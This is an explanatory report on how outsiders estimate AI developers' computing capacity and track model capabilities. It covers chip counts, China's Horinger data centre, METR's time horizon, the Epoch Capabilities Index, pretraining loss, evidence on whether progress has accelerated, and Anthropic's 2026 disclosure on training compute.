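Spending can grow faster than the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter, the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% so far that year. Anthropic had also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, possibly well above the usual price.

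Securities filings can also contain clues about other companies. In its annual report for the fiscal year ending in January 2026, Nvidia said that an "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying services from Nvidia's cloud customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so Epoch AI thinks it is very likely that company. The filing is evidence that OpenAI is a large user, but it doesn't help count OpenAI's chips because Nvidia gave no amount.

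### Who owns a chip and who uses it

It is easier to estimate who owns AI chips than who uses them, because chip makers sell to the owners, while leases are often secret. Of the five developers below, only SpaceXAI runs its models mostly in data centres that outsiders can identify as its own. It also has the narrowest range in Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Main source of chips |
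|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Part of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Part of Meta's fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own sites in Memphis |

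Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the time, roughly a quarter of the world total. About half of its capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's Gemini models. DeepMind shares the rest with services such as recommendation systems. A ranking by ownership would therefore put Google far ahead of OpenAI, even though DeepMind may have been using slightly less compute than OpenAI.

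The evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity conflicts. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of the year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because it used many Amazon and Google chips. Epoch AI bases its estimate mainly on the memo, but gives a wide margin of error because the memo is one company's account of a competitor. The Indiana campus, which had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, provides some independent support for the memo's figure.

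Even with a complete set of leases, an outsider would have to decide which chips to count as a company's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and counting those chips as OpenAI's might increase OpenAI's total by about 25%. Epoch AI leaves them out because OpenAI does not pay for them, but it includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, which does pay.

### China and resold chips

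Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity mainly from satellite images. They left out one of the three zones because its buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The other two zones contained four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

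The images also suggested that three of the four buildings were operating. In one image, water vapour seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were moving, because such satellites record different colours at slightly different moments.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses the area's reported occupancy rate, about 76%, to adjust capacity for empty racks, which leaves 170 MW in the three working buildings. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales four months earlier. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

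That works out at 2.1 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, about two and a half times the figure for a GB200. China has abundant electricity, but a gigawatt there supports much less AI compute if the chips are Huawei's. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The share would be nearer 5% using Epoch AI's November dashboard figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. Either way, the gap between the two sites is much larger than the uncertainty in the estimate.

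Outsiders can use component supply to check China's total without finding every site. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Smuggled Nvidia chips are harder to count. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes a comparison of Chinese and Malaysian customs records. Over the 15 months to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia at $80,000 to $150,000 each, a typical price range for AI servers. Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to about 21,000 to 40,000 servers.

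The mismatch fits known smuggling cases but does not prove diversion, because two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for ordinary reasons. For example, an importing country may record where goods were made, while the exporter records where it sent them. Smuggling would not change the world total, since Nvidia's revenue already includes the chips, but it would change each country's share.

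A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad. Customs data would then correctly place the chips outside China, and satellite images would not show who was using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a "know your customer" scheme, in which providers must identify their clients.

### Doubling every seven months or every nine

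Epoch AI has published two growth rates for AI computing capacity that measure different things. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total capacity available so far (the stock) has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the capacity chip makers add each quarter (the flow) has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024.

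After a surge in yearly additions, the total stock of chips can grow faster than the additions for several years. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, as companies bought Nvidia's new H100s after the release of ChatGPT, and then grew 2.5 times a year. The example below follows that pattern, starting with one unit added in 2022 and leaving out all earlier chips.

| Year | Added | Growth in additions | Total | Growth in total |
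|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 times | 7 | 7 times |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.5 times | 22 | 3.1 times |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5 times | 59.5 | 2.7 times |

If additions kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, growth in the total would gradually slow to the same rate. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 show a similar difference, with the total tripling while additions grew by a factor of 2.7.

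The choice of starting year matters even more here because Emberson also fitted the trend to quarterly sales, despite describing the result as growth in total capacity. In the example, additions grow by an average of 3.3 times a year from 2022 to 2025, the same as Emberson's rate. Without the 2023 surge, the average falls to 2.5 times a year.

The computing capacity of the world's largest single data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, but this is a separate trend from the previous two. The record for power at a single data centre has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

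Growth in additions may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the change statistically significant. A lull between chip generations could explain part of any slowdown. Nvidia has begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter, so a count based on sales did not yet include them.

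## How do trackers follow capabilities when tests are outgrown?

A benchmark can fail to show real differences in ability between models because it is still too hard for all of them or because it is saturated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, while o1 and o3 would probably both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

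To follow progress over several years, a tracker needs a scale that extends beyond the top score of any one test. METR rates tasks by how long they take people, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published their models' error in predicting text, a measure that needs no test questions.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. To find out how hard each task is, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a few very slow attempts affect less than they would an ordinary one. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to its results, which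 can be written as:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and s is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

Take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.7 for each doubling of length:

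| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The 80% horizon can be calculated directly. The odds of success are 80 ÷ 20 = 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing that by 0.7 gives about two, so the task has to be two halvings shorter than two hours, or about 30 minutes. The same agent's 99% horizon would be little more than one minute. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

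The horizon describes how difficult a task is, although readers often take it to mean how long an AI can work unattended. On tasks they can do, agents are usually several times faster than people. The chance of success at the 50% horizon also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on each. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which put its horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

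The table below shows how the horizon has grown. The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 release. The last row is a later METR estimate quoted in the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so its current figures for the earlier models may differ.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
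| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had too few long tasks. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. If an agent completes nearly every task, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 230 tasks had to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours.

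METR had tried to fix this in January with version 1.1, which increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This helped briefly, lowering the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But people had completed and timed only five of the 31 long tasks, and METR used estimates for the other 26. By the end of February, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the enlarged suite was already "nearly saturated".

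The new tasks also shortened the horizon's estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The models were the same, but METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties. The doubling time since 2019 remained about 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

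In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Drawing on The Information's coverage, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

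### How much the horizon depends on human times

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models by estimating from the data how human time converts into AI difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, METR's assumption held fairly well. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

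The leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4's release and early 2025, so some of the horizon's growth in that period probably took less improvement than the graph suggests. Each doubling was harder afterwards, but the horizon kept doubling at least as fast. If Fithian is right, the models' underlying ability grew faster in 2025 than in 2023 and 2024, even where the plotted line looks straight.

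The human times are also uncertain. METR treats them as exact, uses only successful attempts, and relies on estimates where nobody finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of METR's data, carried these uncertainties through the calculation, which made the intervals 14% wider. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than it looks from successful attempts alone. If all the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

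The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, since an error that stretches all the horizons by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change it. Such an error could arise if METR's strongest contractors did the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

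For these reasons, METR's growth rate is more dependable than any single horizon. "Doubling every four months or so" is a reasonable summary of the graph, but horizons of 12 hours for one model and 10 for another are almost no evidence of which is better.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Three Epoch AI staff and two researchers from Google DeepMind, which paid for the work, developed the method behind the ECI. It does not need human times. It gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, and predicts scores from the difference:

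expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability, and it depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

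The method can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link them. In the invented example below, both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 50% | 3 |

The scores on the easy benchmark give Old a capability of 1 and Middle a capability of 2. Middle's 27% on the hard benchmark puts that benchmark's difficulty at 3, one unit above Middle's capability. New scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 3, two units above Old's. In practice, a computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by choosing the values whose predicted scores come closest to the known scores.

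Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these had too few links to the others. Difficulty estimates are less reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. If every model scores close to zero on a test, the researchers can tell that it is very hard but not how hard, and they think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of such tests.

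The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change any predictions. In the original paper, the team fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The published ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, that 20-point difference would raise a score from 50% to about 70%.

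The ECI treats ability as a single number, which its creators acknowledge is a simplification. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Even so, the ECI's capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that could be tested this way. Both measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement doesn't show that either would predict performance in other kinds of work.

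Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI compares this with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The two trends overlap for more than five months, during which the best reasoning models were already several points ahead. GPT-4.5, the last model in the slower trend, scored 137.6, only one point more than o1-mini had scored five months earlier.

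The uncertainty matters most in comparisons between the leading models. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within 1.5 points of it, too close to tell from the index which of the four was most capable. These scores predate a Bayesian revision of the ECI in November, so they are not directly comparable with newer ones.

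### Pretraining loss

To measure a model's pretraining loss, a developer gives the model text it has not seen, notes the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it would be 2 for the first model.

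Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using loss as a measure across the industry, because most methods in modern AI rely on intelligence that comes from predicting, or equivalently compressing, a very large body of data. Loss also doesn't saturate the way an exam does, and a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning adds abilities that could be dangerous.

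Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Models at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. That forecast is a judgment, because nobody can work out from the curve which abilities appear at which loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at the losses OpenAI had already reached.

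Two weeks later, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve. It falls from 0.313 for the first Claude, in March 2023, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to a Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.225. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's much lower numbers therefore don't show that Claude is a better predictor than OpenAI's models.

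Loss is a seriously incomplete measure of capability, as OpenAI's models show. The table lists their losses beside two capability scores, one from Anthropic's own version of the ECI and one from Epoch AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

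GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. At 14 points a year, the 18-point gap equals more than 15 months of progress. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after loss is measured. GPT-4.5 even has a clearly lower loss than o3 but is much less capable, so a rule based on loss alone would have restricted GPT-4.5 first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

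Comparing losses is difficult even within one company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that losses depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a new tokenizer can change the average loss without any change in the model. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its curve may not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little unseen data to test on.

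Loss is therefore most useful for tracking one developer's pretraining over time. It can't replace tests of finished models, and outsiders can use it only if the developer publishes it, because they rarely have access to a model from before reinforcement learning.

### Has progress accelerated?

There is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, at least in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI first reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024 and METR's time horizon 40% faster in October. It linked both changes to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing matches only loosely, because the April change came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

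Epoch AI later ran a stricter test for *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers tried eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, compared its predictions with later data, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a curve only because it is flexible enough to fit past data. They judged the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

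Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test doesn't establish the shape of the curve.

Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. That may be why the newer training methods helped less. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

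The other three results are less independent than they look. FrontierMath contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index, and programming is central to METR's tasks and important in the ECI. All three consist largely of problems whose answers a computer can check, and checkable answers also make a subject suitable for reinforcement learning. The acceleration may be smaller, or absent, in work where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

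Whether progress sped up again in 2026 is more disputed. Cotra and Denain's (2026) analysis for METR with Tom Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The calculation leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model. The ratio is uncertain. 机器之心 reports a range of roughly 4 to 10 and adds that METR saw no comparable acceleration in the ECI.

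Part of the change may be particular to OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, applying the research it had accumulated to much larger training runs. That would make loss fall suddenly even if the field's pace had not changed. This account fits Mowshowitz's reading of the same graph, in which GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape could be a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

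Anthropic's curve is a rough check, because a general acceleration should appear there too. Its loss fell by 0.063 between March 2023 and April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. If Anthropic's internal model is included, the loss fell by another 0.025 by November, about twice the earlier rate. The comparison uses few points and depends on splitting the curve at April, but it supports gw's view that catching up explains much of OpenAI's sevenfold change.

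Anthropic's capability scores are stronger evidence of a recent acceleration. Its unreleased models rose from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November on its version of the ECI, according to 机器之心. At 14 points a year, that gain would take about nine months, although three months is too short to establish a new rate. METR had access to unreleased models for a report on Anthropic published on 5 November. Cotra (2026) concludes from that report, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic's progress is already at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

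The size of the acceleration depends on how the analyst fits the trend lines. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's graph, which has a recent trend of 29 points a year, with different selections of models. One alternative that fitted well was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's report argues against a jump alone, and dprkay's version also includes faster growth, so both find an acceleration, but they disagree on whether the growth rate doubled. Outsiders can't settle the question because METR was not free to publish most of the data.

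### Contamination, tools and messy work

A test loses its value if its answers were in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. METR keeps many of its tasks private, and when it tests an openly available model through another company's servers, it requires that company to keep no record of the tasks. OpenAI's loss figures have some protection because its codebase is not public. The ECI is more exposed because it includes older benchmarks such as MMLU, whose questions have been on the internet for years. Combining many benchmarks limits the effect of one leaked test, but not the effect of older tests generally leaking into newer models' training data.

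An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. When METR reran the same tasks on a new software framework, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. These changes were within the margins of error, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on the old framework. METR tries to be fair by adjusting the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. It also looks for runs in which a model cheated or ran out of its token allowance.

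Epoch AI has less control over the setup because many of the scores in the ECI come from other organisations, which don't all use the same scaffold for every model. The effect can be larger when developers do the testing. Anthropic gives Fable 5 a score of 169.9 on its own index, more than seven points above Epoch AI's figure. Seven points is equivalent to half a year of progress at the ECI's usual rate. Anthropic tests Claude models in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations. The two indexes may also use different benchmarks.

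The hardest objection to answer is that success on tests doesn't carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, whereas most jobs involve other people, unwritten background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR acknowledges this and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, not to what someone who already knows the project could do.

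METR tested this more directly in its November update by including work that calls for judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

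*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the horizons that Naam extrapolates from ECI scores and METR's graph are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't measure these horizons itself, and the companies' tasks differ from those in the benchmarks. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across valuable kinds of work, so a gap of this size doesn't contradict its results.

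The difference in growth rates is a bigger problem for METR's measure. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did, so the gap widened. METR has found that horizons in other fields start from different levels but grow exponentially in a similar way. If ordinary work followed the same pattern, the ratio between the two horizons would stay roughly constant and METR's time horizon would still be a good guide to the speed of progress. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, but more such data would show whether the benchmark trend also holds for everyday research.

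## How accurate have outside estimates proved?

Outsiders can check an estimate only if a developer later discloses the true figure, and a forecast only once its date has passed. Analysts have been estimating the growth rate of training compute since 2018, longer than any other figure.

### Three growth rates for training compute

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, put the doubling time at about six months. Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, now estimates 5.2 months.

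| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | 3.4 months | 11.5 times | The largest runs, 2012 to 2017 |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | About 6 months | 4 times | Notable models of all kinds, 2010 to 2022 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 5.2 months | 5 times | The top five language models, since 2020 |

OpenAI's series began with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and ended with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used roughly 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. If the record for training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have reached 8 × 10^28 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is nearly 4,000 times smaller. OpenAI had only warned against assuming that the trend would soon stop, and had not forecast as far ahead as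 2023.

The last model in the series, AlphaGo Zero, probably explains much of the difference. It used far more compute than most systems of its time, and GPT-3 used only about twice as much in 2020. A high outlier at the end of a series makes the trend too steep. Epoch AI's 2024 study began about where OpenAI's series ended, so including the AlphaGo systems near the start lowered its growth rate. Over the more than ten years from AlexNet to GPT-4, compute doubled about every five months.

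Sevilla and colleagues used 123 models, so no single model mattered as much, but the estimate still depended on which models they included. Training compute doubled about every six months across models of all sizes since 2010, compared with about every ten months for the largest models since about 2015.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth, four to six times a year, corresponds to a doubling time of 4.6 to 6.0 months. The 2022 figure is at the slow end of that range, so the two estimates roughly agree, although they cover different models.

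The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that half of all notable models are missing from Our World in Data's chart of training compute, which uses Epoch AI's figures, because nobody could estimate their totals. The missing models include almost every leading model of the past year. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, about eight times Grok 4's total, but outsiders have almost no figures to check whether it did.

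### Anthropic's disclosure

The fullest test so far of outsiders' beliefs about training compute came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. These included models that had advanced the state of the art. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed the same thing that day in the article that contained the company's loss curve.

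Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its models but no total for any of them, so nobody can calculate how far off a particular estimate was or check the statement against the company's records.

The disclosure also tests few of Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI had put Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a low-precision figure inferred from benchmark scores, and Claude Opus 4 at 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Anthropic released those models in 2024 and 2025, but the disclosure covers 2026 models, so it doesn't directly test either estimate. There were few estimates for the newest models to check. Three days after the disclosure, Ritchie still described almost all the leading models of the past year as lacking even a crude estimate.

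Individual analysts had made bolder estimates. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI models on the forum LessWrong, had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov revised this guess in a reply to backslashN soon after the disclosure. The last row of the table shows the training compute under the old and new assumptions, calculated with the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens.

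| Assumption | Old guess | New guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Arithmetic used in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chip utilisation when serving users | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Chips needed for training | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Nesov had relied partly on Anthropic's prices. If the company's chips serve users less efficiently than Nesov had assumed, each answer costs more to produce, and a smaller model is enough to explain the price. At a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, a smaller model also trains on fewer tokens, so cutting the parameters by about 30% halves the compute. Halving the ratio halves the compute again. The number of chips falls only by half because they do 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed.

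The old assumptions were plausible, but modest changes to them changed the total by a factor of four. The new total does not confirm Anthropic's statement, because Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit it. Nesov also notes that "most" allows exceptions, and thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic had already corrected an outsider in the same direction in March 2025, when it contacted Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had just written about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to say that it would not consider this a 10^26 FLOP model. The company added that future models would be much bigger, according to Mollick's note on the exchange, which Willison (2025) reproduced. That may well have been true. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model several times larger could still be below 10^26.

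Anthropic's spending would have been a poor guide to the size of its models. At 40% utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP training run would take about 70 million H100-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. That is 1.4% of what the company spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, by You's figures. The rest pays for serving users, experiments and other training runs, and it can grow quickly even if no single run does.

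### Why these errors tend to run upwards

An outsider who infers compute from a model's capability assumes that its developer gets as much out of each operation as other developers do. If that assumption is wrong, the result is:

estimated compute = true compute × (developer's efficiency ÷ typical efficiency)

Suppose most developers need 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain score, but one needs only 8 × 10^25. Anyone who estimates that developer's compute from the typical relationship between compute and score will get 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is three times the true amount and wrongly puts the developer above a 10^26 threshold.

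Inferring compute from performance would underestimate an inefficient developer's compute, but these underestimates do not cancel out the overestimates among leading models. A model can lead the rankings because its developer used more compute than others or used it better. An outsider who attributes the whole lead to compute will overestimate most for the developers with the most advanced methods. Epoch AI's test on models with known compute produced errors in both directions, but the large overestimate for DeepSeek-V2 involved a developer known for efficient training.

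General progress in training methods adds to the overestimate. Nesov guesses that the methods introduced in 2026 improve results about as much as tripling the compute would. If so, a developer could use 10^26 FLOP to match a model that had needed 3 × 10^26. Estimates that assume a company scaled up from its previous model can also be too high, since the company may have improved its methods instead.

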